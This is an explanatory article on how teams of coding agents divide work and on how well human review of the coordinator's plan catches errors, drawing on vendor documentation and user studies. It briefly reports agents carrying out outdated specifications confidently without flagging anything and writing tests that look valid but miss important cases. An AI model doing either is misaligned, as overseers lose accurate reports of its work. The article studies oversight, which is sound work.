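# Human review of the plan and compounding errors in teams of coding agents

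## How a team of coding agents divides a programming task

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer. The model writes a request, such as to open a file, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Suppose someone reports that a shop's checkout page crashes when the basket is empty. The agent searches the code for that page, opens a few files, changes some lines, runs the code, reads the error message and changes the lines again. It repeats these steps until it judges the job done or reaches a limit on time or cost. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code all work this way.

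All three products also let one agent, the coordinator, start others, called workers. (The vendors mostly write "main agent" and "subagent".) The coordinator splits the job into tasks, gives each task to a worker and combines the results. Each worker is also a coding agent, with its own prompt and conversation. The coordinator's plan sets out the goal, the tasks and the order of work, and some tools let a person stop the coordinator to read and edit the plan before work continues. This is useful because a plan takes minutes to read, while the resulting code can take days to read.

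This arrangement raises the questions of how well the pause works as a check on what the agents will do, and how agents with separate prompts and partial knowledge of the code make one another's errors worse. The questions are related because the person at the pause reads the plan, and some of the errors may start in what the plan leaves out.

### The context window

A language model works from the text of its conversation and can take in only a limited amount at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The instructions, the user's request, every file the agent has opened, the output of every command and the model's own replies all count toward the limit.

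A line of code is very roughly ten tokens, so a model with a context window of a million tokens could hold perhaps 100,000 lines if it held nothing else. The Linux kernel has around 40 million. In practice, the available space is often smaller. In a sample log entry in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, the program compacted a worker's conversation at 167,189 tokens, replacing the older part with a summary. An agent in a large codebase therefore never sees all of it at once. It searches, opens what looks relevant and works from that.

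Problems can start well before an agent's context window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on the ideas behind Codex, describes how test logs and search results bury useful information ("context pollution") and how performance falls as less relevant detail builds up ("context rot"). The vendors give this as their main reason for using workers. A worker does the noisy reading in its own window and sends back a summary, which leaves the coordinator's window for requirements and decisions. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the write-up of a talk to programmers, adds that an agent writes better database code when it sees only the database files. That is a practitioner's judgement and may well be right, but the second question is about the same narrow view that he recommends.

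### Working copies, merging and tests

Two agents that edit the same folder at the same time can overwrite each other's files. Human programmers usually avoid this problem with a version-control system, most often Git. Each programmer edits a working copy, which is a separate folder containing the project's files. Git calls an extra folder of this kind a worktree. Somebody then merges the copies using Git, which compares each copy with the version they both started from and combines the changes. If two programmers have changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops the merge so that a person or an agent can choose what to keep.

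Git compares text and does not run the program, so a merge without conflicts can still produce a program that doesn't work. Programmers check for this with tests, small programs that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the one the test's author expected. A test for a shop's code might put two items in a basket and check the total. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and here the author is often an agent. Osmani warns that agents can write tests that are technically valid but miss the cases that matter.

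Coding agents do not always work in separate copies of the code. According to Anthropic, a worker in Claude Code starts in the coordinator's folder unless a setting gives it an isolated worktree. OpenAI advises Codex users to start by using parallel agents for reading-heavy jobs such as exploration and testing, and to take more care when several agents write code at once.

### A refund feature, from request to merged code

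For example, the owner of a web shop might ask a coding agent to add a way to refund orders. The coordinator first explores the code to find out how the shop stores its orders, which module connects to the payment company and how the customer's account page gets its data. Then it writes a plan with three tasks. Agent A writes the database code, agent B the payment code and agent C the web page. The plan's only instruction about the money is "record the refund amount".

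The plan already omits some of what the coordinator learned. The coordinator may have read thirty files and written a plan of half a page, and a person who reviews the plan sees only that half page.

Next the coordinator writes each worker a brief, the message the worker starts from. A brief typically names the task, the files to work on and the form in which to report back. Osmani gives three real briefs for a small bookmarks manager. One worker builds the database file and writes a report on it, a second does the same for the rules that check user input, and a third reads both reports before writing the part of the program that answers web requests. The third worker has to wait, but it starts out knowing what the first two reported building. In the refund example, A, B and C all start at once, so none of them has a report to read. Each works from its own brief and whatever it finds in the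 existing code.

The three agents work in parallel, each in its own copy of the code. Each makes dozens of small decisions that the plan left open, such as what to name a database column, what to do if somebody requests the same refund twice, and which message to show when the payment company refuses. The other two cannot see these decisions in the code until the copies are merged. Agents can tell each other about some of them in messages. Osmani describes a demonstration with agent teams, an experimental mode of Claude Code, in which the agent building the server side of a search feature sends the agent building the page the exact request format and the fields returned. But an agent has to think of sending such a message and guess which of its decisions matter to the others.

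When the workers finish, each reports to the coordinator. A might report in two sentences that it has added a table for refunds, with functions to write and read it, and that its tests pass. The files A read, the approaches it tried and dropped, and any doubt it had about the word "amount" stay in its own conversation unless it mentions them. The report is deliberately short because a coordinator that took in everything its workers had read would soon fill its own context window.

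The coordinator then merges the three copies. A, B and C worked on different files, so Git combines them without a conflict. The coordinator runs the tests, which each worker wrote for its own part, and sends the owner a summary based on the workers' summaries. So far no person or agent has checked that A, B and C use "amount" to mean the same thing.

### Fixed roles and delegation during the run

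The refund plan assumed that the coordinator could decide how many workers to start and what to give them. In most earlier systems, a developer decided before the run began what the roles and tasks would be and where agents would wait for each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this older design static concurrency in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. Their examples include ChatDev and MetaGPT, which give agents specialised roles in a set development process, and CodeR, which repairs reported bugs by following a task graph drawn up beforehand.

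Hingel (2026), in *Coordinator-Implementor-Verifier Pattern for Dev Teams*, a guide for the software vendor Augment Code, describes a version with three roles. A coordinator breaks a specification into tasks and orders them by dependency. Implementors carry out the tasks in separate worktrees, each with only the context the coordinator has prepared for its task. A verifier checks every result against the original specification and sends failed tasks back with comments, for up to three attempts. A fixed scheme like this makes it clear in advance who checks whose work, but it requires someone to foresee how the job will divide. Work on refunds divides fairly naturally into database, payment and page tasks, while a crash with an unknown cause can't be divided until somebody has found the cause.

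In dynamic concurrency, the other type that Li and colleagues distinguish, the coordinator decides during the run whether and when to start workers and what instructions to give them. They compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with this ability switched on and off, and found mixed effects on success. They also read program code and run records to see how each product handles its workers. The products differ enough that "a team of coding agents" means something different in each.

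**Codex** starts workers one at a time. Its coordinator launches each worker with a single assignment and can continue immediately, so the first worker may be busy before the coordinator has planned the rest. The coordinator then does its own share of the work, exchanges messages with the workers and takes in their results as they arrive. In runs that used workers, Li and colleagues found that the first one started at a median of 4.0% of the way through the run, compared with 22.1% in Claude Code and 26.0% in Kimi Code. At 4%, there may not yet be a complete plan for a person to review. According to OpenAI, current local versions of Codex start workers when the user asks for them, or when a project's instruction file (AGENTS.md) or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for them. ChatGPT Work can also start workers, and its Ultra setting lets the model do so without being asked.

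According to a user's report on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, the call that starts a worker in the newer version of Codex has only three fields: a task name, a message and fork_turns, which sets how much of the coordinator's conversation the worker receives. Vaughan (2026) explains in a blog post, *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2*, that the worker gets the full history if the coordinator leaves fork_turns out. Users in another forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, came to the same conclusion after comparing two machines. Each had started about 350 workers, but the one whose workers were started from a long-running session had used 2.6 times as many tokens. One user had Codex inspect its own source code and reported that the copied history leaves out, among other things, the model's reasoning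 and the records of its tool calls. These accounts agree, but none is an official statement. If they are right, agent B in the refund example would have the owner's original request in front of it, but not the decisions A made after both had started.

**Claude Code** does nearly the opposite. A worker normally starts with an empty conversation. Anthropic lists what it does get:

- a system prompt of its own
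- the task message that the coordinator wrote
- the project's standing instructions, from files named CLAUDE.md, together with saved memory
- a snapshot of the state of the Git repository
- the full text of any skills that its definition names

A worker does not see the conversation with the user or the files that the coordinator has already read. The snapshot dates from the start of the coordinator's session, so a worker that starts two hours later has two-hour-old information unless it checks again. Two built-in workers that do research for the coordinator get neither the standing instructions nor the snapshot. Any project rule that matters to their search, such as "ignore the vendor directory", has to be repeated in the brief. Unlike other workers, a fork inherits the whole conversation, as in Codex.

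For bigger jobs, Claude Code has a second method, in which the coordinator writes a short program that starts the workers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example that looks for missing login checks in a web application. One worker lists the files, then the program starts one worker per file, each with a one-sentence task message containing the file's name. By default, up to 16 workers can run at once and up to 1,000 in one run. The program stores the intermediate results, and only the final answer enters the coordinator's context window. This saves a lot of space but gives the coordinator less information. In the example, the program's last line discards the empty results of workers that failed, so the final list can leave out a few files without any sign that they are missing.

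In **Kimi Code**, the coordinator explores and divides the job, then fills in a shared template with a different assignment for each worker. It starts the workers together and waits for all of them to finish. Li and colleagues follow one such run, in which the job was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data, within 40 minutes. The coordinator wrote the common parts itself, including the code that reads sequence files. At 17.5 minutes it handed 22 of the tool's commands to 20 workers, all of which started within 11 seconds. Each worker got particular source files to write, a description of how to connect to the common code, and an instruction to compare its output with that of the original program. The 40 minutes ran out while the coordinator was still waiting for the batch, before it could combine the pieces. Unlike the seqtk assignments, the refund plan doesn't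 describe to A, B and C how their parts connect.

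## How pausing and editing the plan works, and which errors it can reach

Suppose the owner of the web shop reads the refund plan and wants to change a line. The product and the stage of the work determine which agents receive the change. Some tools ask for approval before any worker starts, and some let a person stop the coordinator during the run. In others, people and agents edit the same document, or the coordinator gives the person a list of choices it could not settle. One product may combine several of these methods. The makers' documentation is good evidence of how these controls work, but not of whether using them leads to better code.

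### Approval before the work starts

Claude Code offers this as plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user switches it on with a key press or by starting a request with "/plan". Claude then reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan. The program blocks changes to the source code until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has allowed permission checks to be bypassed.

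The user sees the text of the plan and a short menu. One choice approves the plan and lets Claude continue in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, checks its actions. Another approves the plan but leaves the user to confirm each file edit. The last sends Claude back to planning with the user's comments. The user can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly.

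A sample plan on an Anthropic training page shows what a reviewer might read. After the steps for building a status panel, it lists a risk: the data source accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel must keep copies of earlier responses. It ends with the proof that the job is done, which is a test covering four cases and a screenshot that matches the approved design. If the limit were actually 20 requests a second, a reviewer who knew that could quickly correct the plan.

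*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar mode in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The agent has only read-only tools while it plans.

An edit at this point can affect all of the code, since none exists yet, but it reaches the workers only through the coordinator. OpenDev's workers start with a fresh conversation, as Claude Code's normally do. If the owner changes "record the refund amount" to "record the refund amount in cents", agents A, B and C receive the change only if the coordinator copies it into all three briefs or points them to the plan. The owner has approved the plan but not the briefs, which the coordinator may not have written yet. An optional setting in Claude Code also lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving the plan. The coordinator then keeps the plan but loses the exploration behind it, so it too lacks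 anything the plan omits, unless it looks again.

Intent, a desktop program from Augment Code for running several agents, adds a review of the tasks. *Intent Walkthrough* (Galstian, 2026), a guide written for the company, describes three checkpoints, at which the person reviews the specification (Intent's word for the plan), then the list of tasks, and finally the changed code. Galstian suggests checking the task list for tasks that touch the same files without a fixed order and for tasks that have no basis in the specification. Hingel, writing for the same company six days earlier, counts two mandatory checkpoints and treats editing the specification as an optional step between them. In both accounts, a person reviews the plan before any agent writes code, but it is unclear from them how often Intent makes that person stop.

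### Stopping the coordinator during the run

Intent's user can also stop the coordinator at any time and edit the specification, according to Augment Code's *About Intent*. By then, agents have added to the original goals and tasks a record of the work they have finished and the assumptions, trade-offs and decisions they made. A separate tab shows their changes to the code. In the refund example, the owner might discover that agent A has created a column for whole cents, which was not in the original plan.

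Augment Code does not explain whether stopping the coordinator also stops the workers. If the workers don't stop, they keep producing code from the old plan while the owner edits it.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a panel that lists the workers in an agent team. The user can open one worker's conversation and interrupt the worker, send it a message or stop it. This is quick and the correction is certain to arrive, but it reaches only that worker. A user who writes "use cents" to agent A still has to tell B, C and the coordinator, which will later merge the work. Agents have the same problem when they message each other, because they must send a separate message to each recipient.

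### Editing a document that everybody shares

Augment Code designed Intent around this problem, and when it announced the product, it complained that agents' prompts go stale in other tools. In Intent, people and agents read and write the same specification. According to Augment Code's essay on the design, the person edits and approves the first draft, and the agents later add what they found, what changed and which constraints they ran into.

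The open-source Routa also has a shared document. Its coordinator has no tools for editing files and delegates all the coding. According to *Coordinator*, the page that describes this agent, its instructions are to update a "Spec note" as the source of truth whenever plans change, tasks finish or somebody makes a decision, and to keep the note focused on the goal, without implementation details. The coordinator might therefore leave out the unit in which a shop stores money, and two workers could choose different units.

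A worker agent that is already running does not automatically receive an edit when the person saves it. If agent B read the specification an hour ago, its conversation still contains the old wording after the file changes. B gets the new wording only if it reads the file again, the surrounding program inserts the new text, or the coordinator sends a message.

Augment Code claims that updates "propagate to all active agents", and Galstian repeats the claim. The company does not explain which of these mechanisms Intent uses or how long the update takes. In Claude Code, a worker keeps working from its original brief unless it rereads the plan or gets a message. A Codex worker apparently starts with a copy of the conversation, which would not contain later edits.

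Even a worker that receives the edit has already written code under the old wording. If agent A has built a database column for amounts in euros, it must find and change everything that depends on that column. The shared document can also be out of date. Augment Code warns in its own essay that agents will carry out an outdated specification confidently, without reporting that anything is wrong.

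### Giving the person a list of open choices

In the other variants, the person reading the plan has to notice what it leaves out. A coordinator can make this easier by listing what it does not know. Galstian's sample specification, for a feature that checks login tokens, ends with two open questions: how to label cancelled tokens in the database, and how many seconds two computers' clocks may differ before the program rejects a token. Each question has a default answer, such as 30 seconds for the clocks. Whether or not the person changes a default, workers who read the specification see the same value instead of each choosing their own.

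Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, made such a list a fixed part of their method. They used Claude Code to write new versions of ten Linux utilities, including the text-search tool grep and the build tool make, from the manuals alone. The agents could not look at the existing source code or run the existing programs. The work before coding went as follows:

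1. An agent turned the manual into a checklist of documented behaviour and a set of tests.
2. Another agent designed the program and recorded every place where the manual was silent or ambiguous.
3. It passed these places to the human operator, with a suggested resolution.
4. The operator chose, and the decision became part of the implementation plan.
5. A separate critic agent compared the design and the plan with the manual, and the planning agent revised them until the critic had no more objections.

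Shafique and colleagues report that this stage went smoothly for most programs. The designs rarely needed major changes, and most of the effort went into resolving ambiguities. But many important ambiguities only became apparent during coding, when two features interacted or an agent had to make a concrete choice, so the operator had to stay available. When neither the manual nor the tests settled a question, the operator could run the original utility on the same input and use the result to decide. An agent that later audited the finished program could also return a genuine ambiguity to the operator instead of accepting or rejecting the code.

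The study compares the finished programs with versions written by people, so it cannot show how many errors the questions prevented. Manuals for old Linux utilities are also unusually thorough specifications, and a shop owner's request for a refund feature would probably leave more details undecided.

An agent also has to stop and ask questions. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, though Claude still asks when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on questions. Auto mode is the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, and the first approval option in the usual plan mode menu also turns it on. If the owner approves the refund plan with that option, the agent is less likely to ask about "amount" later.

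### Workers' plans that no person approves

Workers can write plans too. In Claude Code's agent teams, a worker that starts while the coordinator is in plan mode can only read until its own plan is ready. It then sends the coordinator a request for approval.

In older guides, the coordinator makes this decision instead of the person. In *Claude Code Swarms*, the worker stays in read-only mode until the coordinator approves its approach. According to a guide on claudefa.st, the user could influence the coordinator's decision only through criteria in the original prompt, such as approving only plans that include tests.

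Anthropic's current documentation describes a weaker check, in which Claude Code approves the worker's plan in the coordinator's session as soon as the request arrives, "without the lead reviewing it". Anthropic calls this "the designed exception" to its rule that workers' permission requests go to the user. So the worker waits for approval, but neither a person nor the coordinator evaluates the plan.

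The worker's edits and commands still go through the usual permission system, and one agent cannot give the user's consent on behalf of another. A development team can also write a hook, a small program that runs whenever an agent creates a task and can reject the task. But each permission prompt shows the user a single action, and it's hard to judge a design from a series of single actions. In the refund example, the owner would approve half a page from the coordinator, but the detailed plans of A, B and C would go through without the owner reading them, and those plans are probably where the word "cents" would first appear.

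### What plans contain

In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) looked for plans that developers had saved with their code. In May 2026 they searched 36,710 open-source projects on GitHub for text files in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini might use for plans. They found 85 files in ten projects. The average plan had 876 words, and the longest had 5,227.

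One of the plans moves a project's automated tests from one online service to another. It names the files involved and requires proof that the new service works before anybody switches off the old one. Abubakar and colleagues sorted the sections of all 85 plans by the kind of guidance they give an agent:

| Kind of guidance | Plans that have it, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
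| Files and locations | 46 |
| Testing and validation | 40 |
| Project context | 29 |
| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |
| Tooling and build configuration | 20 |
| Analysis and findings | 18 |
| Task breakdown | 13 |

A reader of these plans would mostly learn what the agent was going to do, where, and how it would check the result. Agreements about how one part passes data to another would most likely fall under architecture and design, but fewer than a third of the plans had a section for that. None of the nine categories is for open questions. The plans may still cover such matters in other sections. For example, a plan can specify a unit of money in the middle of an implementation step.

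The sample is also small and lopsided. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, and one developer contributed 67 across two related projects, so the counts mostly reflect one person's way of working. The search missed plans that developers kept on their own computers or saved in other folders. The project histories cannot show whether a person edited a plan before the agent used it.

Abubakar and colleagues recommend that every plan cover steps, locations and tests, and say that a plan missing any of these is probably underspecified. They did not test this advice. They call the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question, and propose comparing changes made with and without a plan by how quickly projects accept them and how often projects later undo them.

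### Errors that a reader can and cannot reach

The contents of a plan limit what its reader can correct. For this purpose, errors in the finished program fall into three classes.

Some errors are visible in the plan. Suppose the refund plan had a step to delete an order after the customer is refunded. The owner, who needs old orders for the accounts, would see the mistake without reading any code and could correct it by changing one sentence.

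**Errors left open by the plan.** The instruction "Record the refund amount" is correct but doesn't name a unit. A might store a refund of €19.99 as 1999 cents, and C might then show the customer a refund of €1,999. The reader can prevent this only by noticing that the unit is missing. A programmer who has worked with payments might ask about it at once, but the owner may never have thought about how computers store money.

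Some errors arise only during the work, and even a complete plan may give no sign of them. For example, Agent B might write code that sends the refund again when the payment company is slow to answer. Shafique and colleagues describe real cases of this kind. For ptx, a program that makes indexes, the agents chose a method whose running time grows with the square of the input size, while the existing program's running time grows in proportion to it. In the larger programs, fixing one feature often broke another.

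The boundary between the classes can move. A coordinator that lists "cents or euros?" as an open question makes a gap visible to the reader, and so does a more detailed plan. Shafique and colleagues' experience suggests a limit to this, since their planning agent and its critic could not foresee many of the ambiguities that arose during coding.

Later checks can also miss a gap in the plan. Galstian concedes that Intent's verifier, which compares the code with the specification, will not check for a property that the specification never mentions. The verifier therefore cannot check the unit if nobody wrote it down.

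### A simple model of the errors that remain

A small formula shows how these limits combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from a study:

Errors left = F(1 − v·d) + E

F is the number of errors that the finished program would contain if nobody reviewed the plan. The share of these errors visible in the plan is v, and d is the chance that the reader catches and corrects a visible one. E is the number of errors that the reader's edits add.

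Take F = 10, v = 0.4, d = 0.5 and E = 0.5. Four of the ten errors are visible and the reader catches two of them. Eight remain, and the edits add half an error on average, which makes 8.5. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Edits add no errors (E = 0) | 8.0 |
| The reader catches every visible error (d = 1) | 6.5 |
| Twice as many errors are visible (v = 0.8) | 6.5 |
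| Half as many errors at the start (F = 5) | 4.5 |

The number of errors at the start matters most. Reviewing the plan does not change it, though a clearer request or a better model might. Of the factors a plan checkpoint can change, v matters most, because it limits how many errors careful reading can remove. With v at 0.4, even a perfect reader who adds no errors leaves six of the ten. Doubling either v or d leaves 6.5 errors, but with v doubled, a perfect reader of the fuller plan would bring the number down to 2.5. In practice, raising v may lower d, since a plan that spells out every choice is longer and people may skim it.

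Editing can also add as many errors as it removes. In the example, the reader removes two errors, so edits that add two leave the program no better than before. If only one error in ten is visible, the reader removes half an error on average, and the original E of 0.5 is enough to cancel that improvement.

For a pause during the run, d must also include the chance that the correction reaches the workers in time. If half the corrections arrive too late or not at all, d falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and 9.5 errors remain.

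The formula's least realistic assumption is that every error is equally bad. Showing a customer a refund a hundred times too large is worse than showing a clumsy error message, and a reader who catches only the worst error may prevent most of the harm.

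## What people catch and what they break when they edit a plan

Researchers could give people plans with known flaws, let some of them edit the plans, and compare the results to measure how many visible errors readers catch and how many their edits add. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a coordinator's coding plan. The closest test used everyday errands such as booking a flight, and its participants were crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), not programmers.

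### Six errands, with and without editing

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a digital assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when the study appeared. For each of six errands, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation, without spending real money or booking real flights.

Some participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to accept it as written. Separately, some could check and correct each action as the assistant went along, while the rest had to accept whatever it did. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Those who could edit the plan had buttons to add, delete or split steps, and could also retype the text. Everyone earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

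He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 (leaves out part of the task) to 5 (covers all of it in the necessary detail). Three of the assistant's six plans were flawed and three were perfect. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Average quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it, a small but statistically significant drop. The table shows each errand separately. Each range covers two groups, one that could correct the assistant's actions and one that could not.

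| Errand | Flaw in the assistant's plan | Quality, no editing | Quality, editing | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair | A superfluous last step | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
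| Alarm clock | None | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

In the currency errand, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Step 1 of the plan logs in to the account. Step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", lists the purchase as item 2.1 and the sale as item 2.2. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. A human assistant would do both. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants only had to split step 2 with a button made for that purpose. Around 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result.

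The plan for the currency errand covers the whole request in a sensible order. A reader can see the flaw only by remembering how the assistant will execute the steps. That may be why so few people found it.

Editing did little for the other two flawed plans. The last step in the TV repair errand was to notify the user, but the assistant had no action for doing so. In the run that He and colleagues print, the assistant sent the repair request twice. Deleting the step would have helped, but the average quality of the plans went down after editing.

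Editing did the most damage to the alarm clock plan, which had correctly set an alarm for 7:30 on weekdays, cancelled Thursday's and set a new one for Thursday evening. Edits to this plan led to about 16 fewer correct results, slightly more than the number gained by editing the plan for the currency task. He et al. don't list the harmful edits. Some may have been slips, since participants used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one, and some asked for an undo function. The bonus and the row of editing buttons may also have encouraged people to change plans that were fine. A programmer who can approve a plan with one key press has less reason to make unnecessary changes.

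In the worked example for the model of errors left after review, the reader caught half of the visible errors, but the catch rate for the currency flaw was closer to one in nine.

### When editing pays

Whether it is worth letting people edit depends on how often the plans are flawed. If p is the share of flawed plans, g the gain from editing a flawed plan and h the harm from editing a good one, then:

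Net change in correct results = p·g − (1 − p)·h

Based on the midpoint of each range in the table, editing raised correct results by an average of 2.7 percentage points on the three flawed plans and lowered them by 6.3 points on the three perfect ones. With these numbers, editing would improve results overall only if more than 70% of the plans were flawed, because the gain (g) and the harm (h) balance when the proportion of flawed plans is h/(g + h) = 6.3/9.0.

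That figure is very rough. Most of the differences for single errands are small enough to be chance, and overall, editing made no significant difference to the share of correct outcomes. The three flawed plans were also for the three errands that people in a pilot study considered riskiest, so the study can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of worrying about money. Still, the formula suggests that editing becomes harder to justify as models write better plans, unless people also get better at leaving good plans alone.

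Participants were not good at telling perfect plans from flawed ones. He et al. asked them whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and counted an answer as right if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Scores averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups, and someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also score 50%. On the three flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of answers were right, depending on the task and the group. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

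Editing didn't improve these judgements, and for the alarm clock it made them slightly worse. It also made the work more demanding and frustrating. People who edited became less confident in their plans in general, but no better at picking out the bad ones.

The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of results were correct among people who had to accept the assistant's actions, compared with 22% to 23% among those who could correct them. Across the whole study, 235 of 717 perfect plans still led to a wrong result. Correcting actions could not fix the currency errand, because someone who noticed during execution that the sale of dollars was missing could not go back and add it to the plan.

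### Sending the plan back to the model

In that study, people changed the plan themselves. Claude Code also lets a user send the plan back with comments. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from the language model, GPT-4o, were wrong. In one session, participants chose which of two lines the model should start rewriting from, then accepted or rejected the new version.

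After the rewrite, participants rated their trust in the planner at 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the same model without rewriting. But they judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 instead of 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and so read it less critically.

Participants may have trusted the planner more in the rewriting session simply because nobody had told them it was wrong. In the session without rewriting, they learned whether the plan was right before giving their second trust rating. In the rewriting session, they saw a new plan instead.

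Explanations significantly improved judgement, from 1.52 to 1.76. However, each explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, where it failed, for instance by naming a ball the robot had left in the wrong room. A coordinator can't give a reviewer that kind of help unless it has already identified what is wrong with its plan.

### Why programmers plan with the agent

A programmer who reviews a plan for code they maintain knows much more about the job than a crowdworker knows about a simulated bank. Programmers also have a strong reason to concentrate on the plan, because coding agents can produce more code in a week than anyone can read carefully. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived.

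Many experienced programmers don't start from the agent's plan. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes 13 developers observed at work. The 11 who were building new features all controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Studies of plan review therefore leave out part of what programmers do, because someone who writes the plan has already made many of the decisions a reviewer would have to notice.

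For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep control of coding agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

One reason these developers gave for planning with the agent was to keep the code consistent. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a project. It would make an important technical decision in one part of the code, then forget it hours later and make a different one in another part. Agents that work in parallel, as in the refund example, can produce the same inconsistency even if none of them forgets a decision.

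Another reason was that changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. Some developers also had a particular solution in mind, or company rules that the agent had to follow. When one of them couldn't describe what he wanted in words, he wrote the crucial piece of code himself and put it into the plan.

The developers also split large jobs into small tasks that they could test separately. One said that a task leaves little room for error when it specifies a function's inputs and the form of its output. Otherwise the agent has to guess how the function fits into the rest of the program.

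### How much detail is enough

Several developers found it hard to know how much to write. One described a plan for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent that takes the plan literally will write code that goes from X to T to Y. The developer also wanted a setting for the length of the stop, and the need for one is obvious to a person who knows why the stop is there. Another developer found himself explaining too much, for example telling the agent to use Python when that was already clear from the project.

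The developers often couldn't tell in advance which details an agent would need. If they wrote down everything, they lost much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Experience with a particular agent helped, because they learned what it usually got wrong.

### A good plan as proof of good work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also used the plan after the work had finished. Several treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the code by the quality of the plan. One developer said he looked at the plan, mentioned anything he didn't like, and didn't care what the agent did in between.

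This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the plan is good and the agents follow it. Researchers have measured these two conditions separately. The crowdworkers' results give reason to doubt that reviewers can ensure the first, since a tidy plan convinced most of them whether or not it was flawed.

The developers' other shortcuts included taking passing tests as proof that code was correct and skimming summaries for anything odd. Some trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar code library. The developers seldom watched the agent while it worked. A developer who combines these habits may check the plan closely in areas they know and hardly at all in unfamiliar ones, where they would be least likely to notice a mistake later.

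The interviews show what developers say they do, not how many errors got through. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks and worked at companies where cost hardly mattered, so people who supervise long runs with many agents may behave differently.

### What happened to approved plans at Atlassian

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports figures on coding plans from a trial at Atlassian, the company behind the task-tracking program Jira. The trial used HULA, a tool built on GPT-4. An engineer chose an issue, which is a task recorded in Jira, and HULA picked out the files to change and wrote a plan for each. The engineer could edit the file list and the plan, or add instructions and have HULA rewrite the plan. After the engineer approved the plan, a second agent wrote the code.

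The trial ran from July to September 2024. The last two rows of the table are about pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project after other programmers have reviewed it.

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
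| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Project accepted the pull request | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved four plans out of five, but only about one approved plan in eight led to code that a project accepted. The largest drop-off came when the engineers saw the code. Either the plans had problems that the engineers missed, or the agent wrote poor code from good plans. The figures don't distinguish between these causes, or show how often engineers edited a plan before approving it. Some engineers may also have approved a doubtful plan to see what would happen, since approving took only a click. Others may have copied the useful parts of the code without opening a pull request from HULA.

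A survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA suggests that the plans were part of the problem. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, 36% that the plan matched how they would have done the job, and 33% that the finished code solved the issue. Engineers were therefore probably approving plans that they thought were good enough to try.

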